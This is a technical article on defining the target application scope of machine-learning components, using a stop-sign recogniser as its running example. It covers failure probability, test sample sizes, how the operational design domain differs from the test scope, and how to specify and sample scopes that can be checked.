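# Defining the target application scope of a machine-learning component and estimating the probability of use outside it

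## Why a measured failure rate holds only within a domain

Before developers release a machine-learning component, such as one that recognises traffic signs in camera images, they test it on a sample of the situations they intend it for and count how often it fails. Engineers call the set of situations for which they intend and test a component its target application scope. The measured failure rate applies only within this scope, so a safety calculation also needs the probability that a given use falls outside it. Developers can't get this out-of-scope probability from the test and have to estimate it from other sources, such as records of where vehicles drive or expert judgement.

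### Components learned from data

A data-driven component is a software component whose behaviour comes from a model learned from data, together with any checks engineers have built around it. In ordinary software, programmers write code to match a specification of what the program should do. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a stop sign, because it would have to determine whether every possible image contains one. Developers instead collect and label images, and a learning algorithm generalises from these examples. Kläs (2018) concludes in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, a Fraunhofer IESE white paper, that developers can specify the component's expected behaviour only in part and cannot guarantee that it will behave as expected in every case.

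When ordinary software fails a test case, the programmer looks for the fault and repairs it. According to Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, a learned model contains no equivalent of such a fault. If the model misses a sign half covered in snow, there is no faulty line of code to correct. If the overall failure rate is too high, the developers have to build a new model. They also need a new test set, because what they learned from the old one could influence the new model and inflate its test score. Correctness requirements are therefore probabilistic. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of a component that must detect stop signs correctly with a probability of 91%.

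### Deterministic software with a failure probability

Safety engineers have traditionally applied failure probabilities only to hardware. Nobody can predict exactly when a relay will wear out, but a program in a given state always returns the same output for the same input, right or wrong. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that existing safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software for this reason. A trained model that no longer learns is also deterministic, so if it makes a mistake on an image, it will make the same mistake when given that image again.

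The chance is in the inputs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, writes this out. Suppose each possible input x turns up in use with probability P(x), and let e(x) equal 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x), summed over all inputs x.

The first factor, e(x), is a fixed property of the model, while the second depends on where and when the model is used. For example, a model might miss every stop sign that is mostly covered in snow and recognise all the others. Where one encounter in 1,000 involves such a sign, the failure probability is 0.001. In a mountain valley in January, where the share might be one in 20, the same model has a failure probability of 0.05. A failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the population of inputs.

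Kläs and colleagues argue that some systematic faults will survive efforts to avoid and remove them, that this is especially likely in a learned model, and that good techniques exist for estimating how often operation will trigger the remaining faults. Some safety engineers would still prefer to put all the effort into avoiding and removing faults, and Kläs and colleagues do not dispute the value of that work.

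### The stop-sign example

The same paper contains a simple worked example that can illustrate the rest of the subject. A vehicle must stop at intersections that have a stop sign, and one of its components decides whether an image shows a stop sign. If the component reports a sign that does not exist, the car stops needlessly, but if it misses a real one, the car may drive straight across the intersection. Only the missed sign is a safety-related failure here, meaning a wrong output that can lead to harm.

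A missed stop sign does not count against the component if the output comes with a warning that it may be wrong, because the vehicle can then slow down, consult another source of information or ask the driver to take over. Kläs and colleagues set the permitted probability of a miss without a warning at 0.002, or two in every 1,000 encounters with a stop sign, and ask for evidence at a confidence level of 0.9999.

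The figure of 0.002 is illustrative. To set a real one, engineers would start from a target for the whole vehicle function, based on a view of acceptable risk, such as that automated vehicles should cause fewer crashes than human drivers. They would then divide that target among the parts, commonly with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

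Pai works through such a division for an aircraft system that warns the crew when a taxiing plane approaches a no-entry sign. Aviation guidance allows a failure of this severity, classed as minor, a probability of 0.001 per flight hour. The safety analysis that Pai builds on allots 0.0004 per flight to missed signs, then halves the figure on assumptions that include an average of two signs per flight, leaving 0.0002 for the component. The component examines 12 images of each sign and confirms a detection if at least six of them show it, so it can meet this target even if the model inside it misses the sign in up to one image in ten. This calculation treats the 12 images as independent, but Pai concedes that they are not, since successive frames come from the same scene. The paper accepts the assumption for setting a requirement but not for verifying that a product meets one. That seems right,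 because low sun that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

Engineers record this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence and stated assumptions to support a claim about a system, such as that it is safe enough. They break the top claim into smaller claims, and break those down further, until each rests on something concrete, such as a test report. For the stop-sign component, the top claim is that the probability of an unflagged miss does not exceed 0.002, and one of the claims below it concerns the test.

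### What a test on 100,000 images can establish

In statistics, a population is the whole collection of things being studied. Here it is all encounters with stop signs on public streets in Germany, the scope that Kläs and colleagues assume. Testers cannot photograph every encounter, so they draw a sample. The sample is representative if night and day, rain and sun, and city junctions and village lanes appear in it in the same proportions as in the population. Random sampling is the standard way to achieve this. Every image in this test shows a stop sign, because a miss is possible only when a sign is present.

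If the testers collect 100,000 such images, a component that misses exactly two signs in 1,000 will miss 200 of them on average, but the number will vary by chance from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the testers pass any component that misses 200 or fewer, one slightly worse than the target will pass nearly half the time.

A component could have few misses in a test by luck, so the testers calculate an upper confidence bound on its true miss probability. At a confidence level of 0.9999, the bound is the miss probability at which the observed number of misses or fewer would occur in only one test out of 10,000. The component passes if this bound is no higher than 0.002.

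Kläs and colleagues calculate that the component must therefore miss fewer than 149 signs, which puts its observed miss rate below 0.0015, about a quarter under the target. The gap between 149 and the 200 misses expected at the target rate guards against a lucky sample. A component with a true miss rate of exactly 0.002 would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing so few.

The margin depends on the required confidence level and the number of images. At a confidence level of 0.95, the same calculation would allow roughly 176 misses. With 10,000 images instead of 100,000, a component at the target rate would average 20 misses, and at the original confidence level a component could miss only five signs and still pass. With fewer than about 4,600 images, even a component with no misses could not pass, because a model that misses two signs in 1,000 would too often achieve the same result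 by chance.

The confidence level is the long-run frequency with which the procedure yields a bound that holds, not the probability that this particular component is safe. It accounts only for error from the chance selection of images in the sample. The calculation assumes that the developers never used the test images to build the model, that the images are independent draws from the population (a hundred frames of one approach to one sign show a single encounter), and that the labels are correct. Small violations of these assumptions can make the requirement much stricter. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label might conceal a miss, Kläs and colleagues find that the component must miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149.

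Testing on more images reduces the uncertainty due to chance in the measured failure rate, but it does not widen the population from which the testers drew the images. For example, a test set of a million photographs of German streets still covers only German streets.

### Three sources of uncertainty

In 2018, Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer proposed sorting the reasons a model's output may be wrong into three classes, which they picture as the layers of an onion. Kläs summarises the classes in the white paper.

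Model fit is at the core. Any learned model only approximates the true relation between images and signs, so it will make some mistakes even on clean images of the kind its developers intended it for. Testing on held-out data measures this error.

The next layer is data quality. Cameras in use deliver worse images than developers like to work with, because the resolution is low, the sun is behind the sign, or there is dirt on the lens. A representative test set includes such images in their natural proportion, so the average failure rate already reflects them. But the average doesn't show how unevenly the failures are distributed. A component could meet its target failure rate of 0.002 over a whole year and still fail far more often in fog. To estimate the probability of failure at a given moment, developers have to relate failures to input quality, and Kläs notes that the images they need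 most for this are often sparse in a representative sample.

The outer layer is scope compliance, which concerns use of the model in a setting it was not intended or tested for. Poor image quality is a separate problem. If the scope is public streets in Germany, a stop sign in thick fog near Kassel is within it and could have been sampled in the test, while a flawless photograph of a stop sign in Ohio is outside it. A car can also leave the scope without leaving Germany, because the world changes after the test. By Kläs's count, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017.

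### Across the border

The evidence on how much a change of country matters in practice is mixed. *TSCLIP* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows sample images of stop signs from China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia with text in local languages. It also reports that conventional image-recognition networks lose a good deal of accuracy on signs from another region, even when the categories of sign are the same.

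Results are less uniform in a larger benchmark. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million images of 454 types of sign and tested models on countries whose regions they had left out of the training data. ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, classified 94.9% of the German signs correctly and 84.6% of the Polish ones. CLIP, a model that learns from images and text together, did better on the Polish signs, with 97.2% correct against 94.3% for the German ones. Each figure comes from a separate training run and covers many types of sign, so the figures don't measure how a single stop-sign component's accuracy changes between countries. Even so, they make it doubtful that anyone could predict a model's accuracy in one country from its score in another, or even which of the two would be higher.

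France looks like a mild departure from the German test conditions. Its stop signs are red octagons with the word STOP, much like the German ones, and a component that does well in Kehl may do equally well across the Rhine in Strasbourg. It may also do worse, because the junctions, the street furniture or the height of the signs differ. The 100,000 test images include no French streets. Suppose the component has passed its test with 140 misses, and a car relying on it enters France and approaches its first French stop sign. What can the component's makers conclude from the German result about the chance that it misses the sign?

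## What the target application scope is, and what it is not

The developers cannot conclude anything about the French sign from the German test alone, because an encounter in Strasbourg is outside the population they sampled. They have to define exactly where that population ends before they can estimate how often such encounters occur.

### A population with limits in place, time and subject

Kläs defines an application scope as a set of entities or events that share certain properties, and treats this set as a statistical population. Statisticians usually limit a population by place, time and subject matter. The white paper's example, "all valid traffic signs erected in Germany as perceived by passenger cars in 2016", sets all three limits. A sign that road workers have taped over is outside the scope because it is not valid. Images from a lorry are also outside, because a lorry's camera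 sits higher and captures the sign from another angle.

The example leaves open whether the population consists of signs or encounters with signs. Suppose 5,000 cars a day pass a stop sign at a busy junction and five pass one at the end of a farm lane. If testers sample from a register of signs, both signs are equally likely to be tested. If they sample from journeys, the busy sign is 1,000 times as likely to appear. The target of 0.002 limits misses per encounter, so the population has to consist of encounters.

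A target application scope (TAS) consists of a boundary and the frequencies of the inputs within it. In Pai's sum for the failure probability, the boundary determines which inputs to include, and the frequencies give P(x). Without the frequencies, the component has no single failure rate within the boundary.

The time limit also causes a difficulty, because test images come from the past and developers want to know about the future. Read literally, the 2016 scope excludes journeys made in 2017. Developers can set a later end date, but the test then represents the later years only if signs and streets stay much the same. Kläs considers change unavoidable in the long run in any complex setting not governed solely by stable physical laws.

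### The operational design domain

Kläs and colleagues also call the target application scope the "ODD", for operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving, where it has a different meaning. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at Bosch, cites the accepted definition from the engineering society SAE's standard J3016. An ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a particular driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and can require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent.

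Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE never defines "operating condition" or "restriction". The paper starts instead from the operational domain, meaning the terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic in which vehicles drive. Attributes such as road type describe this domain, and each attribute has a set of possible values. If D₁ to Dₙ are these sets, then

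operational domain = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ,

that is, every possible combination of values. The ODD of a given vehicle is the subset of combinations in which its makers designed it to operate safely. In Shakeri's example, the subset is motorways without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. An ODD therefore belongs to one system and changes whenever the makers change the sensors. Standards committees, including the one behind the international standard ISO 34503, speak of an "ODD taxonomy", but Shakeri points out that such a taxonomy really classifies the attributes of the operational domain, from which each maker selects.

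By treating the TAS and the ODD as the same, Kläs and colleagues lose the difference between a vehicle and its parts. A maker might design a car for Germany and Austria that relies on the camera component in Germany and on a map of stop signs in Austria. The car's ODD covers both countries, but the component's scope is only Germany. A component's scope can also be wider than the car's ODD, as when a supplier tests a component in all weathers and sells it to a maker whose car must not drive itself in heavy rain.

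They also leave out how often each situation occurs. An ODD in Shakeri's sense is a set, so a situation is either in it or not. Suppose a component misses one stop sign in 1,000 in ordinary weather and one in 100 in heavy rain. For a fleet that encounters 5% of its stop signs in heavy rain, the miss probability is 0.00145, which is below the target of 0.002. For a fleet on a wet stretch of coast, where the share is 20%, it is 0.0028, which is above the target, even though both fleets stay within an ODD of "public streets in Germany in any weather".

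Abrecht and colleagues add frequencies to the operational design domain (ODD). Their "ODD distribution" describes how often the relevant properties of the world occur, and a separate distribution describes the data that each sensor delivers. In aviation, the ODD is already closer to a target application scope. Pai uses the term for a description of one model's input space, and regards a careful account of the input probabilities as a key requirement in defining it. The European aviation regulator, EASA, also defines the ODD for an individual machine-learning constituent. Equating the ODD with the target application scope does little harm there. But in the car industry, an engineer who reads "ODD" in a test report will probably think of the whole vehicle and won't expect any frequencies.

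### Where the vehicle will really go

An ODD describes the conditions a vehicle is designed for, and the target operational domain (TOD) describes the conditions it will meet. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the TOD as the "real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment". The European project FAME, in *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), follows ISO 34503 and refers to the conditions in which the system "will be expected to operate". Both note that some of these conditions may lie outside the ODD. The difference in wording matters for rare journeys. Hardly anyone would expect a car sold in Kehl to drive to Morocco, but it may, so Moroccan road conditions fit BSI's definition and probably not FAME's.

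The out-of-scope probability is the share of encounters in the TOD that fall outside the TAS. If 30 of every 1,000 stop signs a commuter's car encounters are in France, outside the TAS, and the component keeps running there, the probability for that car is at least 0.03. To calculate this share for a whole fleet, engineers need frequencies for the TOD as well, which neither definition requires.

### In scope and in distribution

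Machine-learning engineers draw another boundary, around the training data. They call an input in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as that data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. This boundary need not match the target application scope, because developers choose training data to produce a good model. For example, Abrecht and colleagues mention that developers can deliberately over-represent rare but dangerous cases.

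Suppose the developers of the stop-sign component collected their German training images between April and October, and added images from Austria to have more examples. A snow-crusted stop sign in Bavaria is in scope even though it looks unlike the training data. A stop sign in Salzburg on a summer afternoon is out of scope, although it closely resembles the training data. If the component misses the Bavarian sign, the miss counts towards the failure rate that a representative test measures. The encounter in Salzburg counts towards the out-of-scope probability. A detector for unfamiliar images might well flag the Bavarian sign but not the one in Salzburg.

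In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found a large mismatch of this kind in a public data set for a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their ODD includes a cone of permitted approaches, in which the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolls no more than 10 degrees to either side. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or about 64%, lay inside the cone, and they removed the other 4,344 before training their model. If they had defined the scope by the training data, it would have included thousands of images from approaches the system is not meant to fly.

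The target application scope also differs from the model scope, which Dario and colleagues define as the set of all inputs on which a given model is correct. Nobody can write this set down, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image. The model scope is also specific to one model, so if the developers retrain the stop-sign component, its model scope changes while its target application scope stays the same.

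*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) combines several of these boundaries in one diagram. The outermost region, W, contains everything the system could encounter, and region C, inside it, is the ODD. The part of W outside C is coloured pink. A third region, M, represents what the model has learned and covers only part of C. The uncovered part of C is coloured grey, and the paper attributes it to missing or faulty data. Gaps inside M, labelled B, show where the model falls short because of its structure or training.

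Their examples come from a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is in the pink area. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images may be in the grey area. A sign is in B if the model failed to learn it because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score.

Hodge and colleagues describe both the grey area and B as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. This uses the term loosely, since a sign in B may be common in the training data. Dario and colleagues instead call a failure on a familiar kind of input an in-distribution error. For the safety calculation, this distinction matters less than where the boundary of C lies. If C is the scope that the developers tested, a representative test includes failures in the grey area and in B in their natural proportion, and only the pink area contributes to the out-of-scope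 probability.

None of the three examples is a road sign outside C that the model handles well. Dario and colleagues deliberately leave such cases out of their diagram because inputs from outside the ODD should never reach the model. But they will reach it if a car crosses the Rhine with the component still running. The French stop sign may then be within the model scope but outside the target application scope, meaning that the component gets it right but the developers have no test result that justifies relying on this.

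### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act sets a legal boundary by defining a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider sets these out in the instructions, the technical documentation, and any promotional or sales materials and statements. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

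Both definitions are current. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change them. Its only changes to Article 3 were to revise the definition of a safety component and add two definitions concerning company size. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products under Section A of the Act's Annex I. Road vehicles come under Section B. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that only a few articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, so most of these duties do not directly bind the maker of a stop-sign component for cars.

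Even where the duties apply, an intended purpose cannot replace a target application scope. An advertisement that shows the car driving itself over the Brenner Pass into Italy could widen the intended purpose without adding any Italian images to the test. Foreseeable misuse covers only some of the ways a component can end up being used outside its scope. It includes a driver switching on a motorway function in a village, but not the authorities redesigning a sign. Misuse is also classified only as foreseeable or not, whereas the safety calculation requires an estimate of how often it happens.

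### Six hard cases for "public streets in Germany"

Kläs and colleagues use "public streets in Germany" as a simplified example of a target application scope. Testing it on awkward cases shows what a finished specification would need.

**A French stop sign just past the border** is out of scope, however closely it resembles a German one. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well driving software obeys traffic signs, matches signs across countries by meaning, since they largely follow shared conventions such as the Vienna Convention of 1968, but a shared meaning does not bring French streets into the German sample. The scope's wording is less clear if the car is still in Germany and its camera picks up a sign on the French side. Kläs and colleagues refer to images taken on German streets, which would include this one, while the older wording, signs "erected in Germany", would exclude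 it. A better wording would specify whether the car's position or the sign's position counts. The car's position is easier to check in operation, and *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests comparing the car's GPS coordinates with the limits of the scope.

The phrase leaves it unclear whether a German sign in a private car park is in scope, because "public" can refer to ownership or to access. A supermarket owns its car park, but anyone may drive in during opening hours. The owner may also have put up the sign without an official order, so it is doubtful whether the sign is "valid" in the sense of the 2016 example. The wording should define "public" by access or by ownership, and specify whose signs count. If the vehicle function works in car parks, developers can include them in the scope and the test, or exclude them and count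 every encounter there as out of scope.

An encounter with a snow-covered stop sign on a public street in Germany is in scope, because the scope definition sets no limit on weather. The test may still omit it. If snow covers the whole sign and labellers have nothing else to go by, they will record that there is no stop sign, and the image will drop out of the sample. The definition should state that hidden signs count, and testers should locate them from road records.

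Developers could instead exclude hidden signs, much as Dario and colleagues require the runway to be fully visible. That would lower the measured failure rate without making the car safer. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a snow-covered sign and the component misses half of these signs. They add 0.0005 to the overall failure probability if they are in scope. Excluding them raises that contribution to 0.001, because Kläs and colleagues count every out-of-scope use as a failure.

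A lorry on a public street in Germany may have a stop sign printed on it, but the phrase does not define whether that picture counts as a stop sign. Under the 2016 wording it would not, since nobody erected it as a valid sign. If labellers mark the picture as a stop sign and the component rightly ignores it, the testers will wrongly record a miss. The scope therefore needs a definition of a stop sign, which should also cover borderline cases such as a stop sign that a road worker holds up. That sign isn't "erected" either, but the car may have to obey it.

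Read literally, the phrase includes a redesigned sign, because a German street with new signs is still a German street. But Kläs and colleagues list an updated design among the ways out of scope, so they must be assuming a time limit that they don't state. Abrecht and colleagues place a similar case, a road sign that requires drivers to stop and that the model has never seen, within the scope of the vehicle system. These views are compatible if the ODD and the TAS are separate. The makers designed the car to obey German stop signs, including future designs, but they tested the component only on the old ones. A better wording would name the sign designs it covers and set an end date, after which the developers would have to confirm that the sample still represents the streets.

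The phrase also includes a replacement camera, and it probably should not. The streets and signs are the same, but a different lens or different image processing changes the pixels. In the terms of Abrecht and colleagues, the ODD distribution is unchanged and the sensor data distribution has shifted. The words "as perceived by passenger cars" at least imply that the images come from some device, but a full wording would name the camera model, its mounting position and its software version. It should also cover ageing, because a lens that has spent eight years behind a windscreen may no longer produce images like those in the test.

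To settle all six cases, the scope could be defined as encounters between a passenger car with a named camera and software version and an officially ordered stop sign of a listed design, on a road open to general traffic in Germany, from January 2022 to December 2024. Encounters would count whether or not anything hides the sign, and each kind would be weighted by how often the fleet meets it. The car can check its position, the date and its camera against this definition, but not whether an authority ordered the sign.

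## How to write a scope that can be checked and sampled

A one-sentence definition like this is a start, but a tester must be able to use it to decide whether any given encounter is in scope, and a colleague should reach the same decision. The tester must also be able to draw a sample that represents all the encounters in scope. The best-known standards come from automated driving and help mainly with deciding what is in scope, so engineers have to look elsewhere for advice on sampling.

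### Attributes and permitted values

To make the decision repeatable, engineers usually split a scope into attributes, such as road type or rain intensity, and list the permitted values of each. The main standard for this is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which sets requirements for a hierarchy of attributes, or taxonomy, and for the format makers use to write down an operational design domain (ODD).

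ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft that went to a vote the year before, sorts the attributes into three groups. Scenery elements stay in one place and include junctions, road surfaces and signs. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery because it stays in one place even though its state changes.

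Some of the draft's rules would improve "public streets in Germany". Whoever uses an attribute has to provide an objective measurement for it, so "light rain" becomes rain of less than 2.5 mm per hour. Permitting a general attribute also permits everything under it in the hierarchy, so "rainfall" without a limit includes cloudbursts. One limit can depend on another, as with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes. BSI (2025) has since turned its own older taxonomy into a guide to applying the ISO standard, with more examples.

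Shakeri gives such specifications a formal grammar. A statement compares one attribute with one value, and a specification joins statements with "and", written ∧. The motorway example becomes

(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h).

At a given time and place, each statement is either true or false, and the situation is in the ODD if the whole expression is true. The developers of the stop-sign component could write part of their scope as

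(country = Germany) ∧ (access = general traffic) ∧ (camera = model K).

In Strasbourg the first statement is false, which makes the whole expression false, however German the sign looks.

Formal notation also brings small slips into the open. Shakeri's prose allows the system to drive at up to 60 km/h, which includes 60 itself, while the formula excludes it. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work, but the grammar already includes negation, written ¬, and this is enough to express ISO's lower speed limit in rain:

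¬((rain > 0) ∧ (speed > 40 km/h)).

When a specification doesn't mention an attribute, Shakeri's basic rule, the "permissive assumption", is that every value of that attribute is allowed. Under this rule, "public streets in Germany" covers snow, redesigned signs and replacement cameras. The omission may be deliberate, since a vehicle maker whose sensors work in smoke doesn't need to mention smoke. But omissions give testers more work, because their sample has to include every value the specification leaves open.

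Checking each statement requires a measurement, and Shakeri leaves open how to allow for measurement error. If GPS is wrong by ten metres, a car on the bridge between Kehl and Strasbourg may appear to be in the wrong country. The developers could treat a strip along the border as out of scope, which would also exclude a few German signs.

ASAM (2025), an association that standardises data formats for the car industry, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025 so that simulators, test databases and cars can all read the same specification. OpenODD is a data model with rules for including or excluding conditions. Engineers can write a specification as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read, and convert between the two. Bosch, Volkswagen and Fraunhofer IESE, where Kläs and colleagues work, helped write OpenODD.

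OpenODD works with any taxonomy, so a team can fill it with ISO's attributes or its own. ASAM currently keeps it in maintenance mode and continues to make small changes. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Andreas Richter of Volkswagen noted at ASAM's 2026 technical seminar that the industry is not always clear on terms such as "ODD" and "taxonomy".

### From conditions on the vehicle to conditions on images

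A camera component receives pixels, so developers have to translate conditions for the vehicle, such as "60 metres before the junction", into conditions on images. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025), a master's thesis from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), sets out a procedure for aviation.

Werner starts with the operating conditions of the whole system and keeps those that matter for the component's task. This narrows some ranges. If an aircraft system works up to 20,000 metres but the component is needed only below 1,000 metres, the component's altitude range ends at 1,000 metres. Werner then converts each remaining condition into something the sensor can register. For a camera used to find a runway, the angle of approach becomes the runway's position in the image.

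For the stop-sign component, a similar step converts distance into size. In a simple camera model, a sign of width W at distance d has a width in the image of

w = f · W / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose the car has to recognise a sign 90 cm wide from 60 metres away so that it can brake gently. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the sign is 30 pixels wide in the image. With a replacement camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, it is only 15 pixels wide, although nothing about the street has changed. Close-up photographs in which the sign is 100 pixels wide, taken from 18 metres, would all satisfy "public streets in Germany" and would not test the component at the distance that matters.

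Werner adds a fourth group to ISO's three, for equipment effects such as blur and noise. The procedure also includes searching for things the model could mistake for its target. A motorway can look like a runway from the air, and a stop sign printed on a lorry looks like a real one.

The result is a table modelled on ISO's format, with two extra columns that give each attribute's distribution and source sensor. In a drone-landing example, altitude runs from 5 to 50 metres and follows a bell curve with a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 7. With the distribution column, the table begins to describe a statistical population. Werner also marks attributes that change these distributions without changing any limit. For instance, aircraft on fixed routes come into conflict in different places and at different rates than aircraft that choose their own routes. An update that made a car's navigation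 software avoid village lanes could have a similar effect.

Separate distributions for each attribute are not enough to define a population. Suppose 10% of encounters happen at night and 10% in rain. If the two are unrelated, 1% of encounters happen on rainy nights, but the share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. If the component does badly mainly on wet signs lit by headlights, its failure rate depends heavily on that share. Developers should therefore also record how often the important combinations occur.

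Dario and colleagues define the domain of their runway detector by four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, exactly one runway fits the aircraft's approach, the whole runway is visible, and the weather is clear in daylight. The approach consists of six ranges, three for position and three for attitude. The data set included position and attitude for every image, so they could check these ranges, but it contained no information on weather or lighting. Their finding that about 64% of the training images were in the domain therefore covers only the approach ranges and is an upper limit on the share that meets the full definition.

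Developers of a stop-sign component can avoid this problem by deciding on the attributes before sending out the recording cars. Storing the rain sensor's reading with each image takes almost no effort. Without those readings, someone will later have to judge the rain in 100,000 images by eye.

Even a careful team may overlook an attribute. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) finds attributes systematically by working backwards from accidents, using a driverless parking system as its example. One hazard is that the system fails to detect an object properly. The paper lists the events between this hazard and a collision, then identifies the conditions that influence each event. Whether the camera detects a pedestrian depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun, the car's speed and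 the curvature of the road. Whether the brakes work in time depends on speed and on whether the surface is wet, snowy or gravelly.

They then give each attribute a unit and a set of ranges. Fog has five classes by visibility, the worst below 60 metres, and light rain means up to 0.25 cm per hour, as in ISO's draft. The analysis also helps to separate conditions that matter to the vehicle from those that matter to its component. A slippery surface belongs in the ODD of a car that must stop at junctions, but it matters to the sign recogniser only if it changes the image, for example through reflections.

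Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the limits automatically, by fitting a decision tree (a set of if-then rules) to records of simulated drives. An engineer should read such rules before adopting them. In the published example, one rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain. Another, for the same lighting, fog and sun, puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain value is no higher than 1.84, so a car at 60 km/h could be both inside and outside. Two more rules, for heavier rain, put fog values up to 2,615.18 inside the domain and higher values outside. Since the paper measures fog as visibility in metres, these rules would include the worse visibility and exclude the better.

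### The sampling strategy as part of the definition

Once testers know every limit, they still have to choose how many images of each kind to collect. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, make this choice part of the definition. Their Stochastic Application Domain Definition has three parts:

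- a description of how the data arise in practice and the context in which the system operates
- the technical requirements for inputs, such as camera settings and resolution
- a sampling strategy, detailed enough for an outsider to draw an equivalent sample

The first two parts let an informed person decide whether a case is in the domain. The sampling strategy specifies how frequent each case is, which corresponds to P(x) in Pai's sum for the failure probability.

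Their example is a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If testers pick parts at random from production, 80% accuracy means that the system has an 80% chance of judging a random production part correctly. But a system could reach this figure by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the testers instead take equal numbers of each colour, the same system scores only 50%. To score 80% on the equal sample, a system that is perfect on blue parts must get 60% of the red ones right, and it would then judge 92% of production parts correctly. A customer who reads "80% accurate" therefore cannot tell what to expect without knowing how the testers chose the parts.

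Testers can combine the advantages of both samples by drawing extra cases of a rare kind and then giving each group its real weight:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of group in use) × (failure rate in group).

The fleet that meets 5% of its stop signs in heavy rain has a miss probability of 0.00145. If half the test images show heavy rain, the raw miss rate will be about 0.0055, far above the target of 0.002, but weighting the heavy-rain results by 5% and the rest by 95% gives 0.00145 again. The testers also learn much more about heavy rain than they would from a random sample of the same size. However, they must get the weights from another source, and any error in the weights directly affects the result.

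Schweighofer and colleagues accept that a written definition will never mean exactly the same thing to everyone. They define the true domain as whatever "average informed users" would together take the text to mean, adapting a standard from product liability law, where courts ask how an average consumer would understand a label. This is a sensible way to settle a dispute about a single image, but it is rather loose for a target of two misses in 1,000. If informed readers disagree about one encounter in 1,000, the disputed cases alone could account for half the permitted failures. Developers can measure the disagreement by having several people independently sort the same few hundred borderline images, and can then reword the definition wherever the answers differ.

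The white paper also lists typical mistakes from TÜV AUSTRIA's audits. Some developers had trained and tested a system meant for use across Europe only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Some domain definitions ignored the technical details of how the data were recorded. In other cases, developers had imitated certain operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real pictures. A snow filter might whiten a photo of a stop sign, for example, but it would not reproduce how wet snow sticks to one side of the sign and hides half the word. The list has no counts, so it doesn't show how common these mistakes are. But these developers had submitted their systems for an audit, so they were probably more careful than most.

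### Deriving the domain from recorded data

The methods so far depend on people who know how the system will be used. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from recordings instead. Each recorded situation is a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as speed and altitude. The points that belong to the domain serve as anchors, and every anchor has an influence that fades with distance. The affinity of a new situation x to the anchor xᵢ is

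αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

This is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. The matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the bell in each direction. The total affinity combines all the anchors:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(x)), multiplied over all anchors.

If two anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest are too far away to matter, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation is in the derived domain if the total reaches a threshold ζ.

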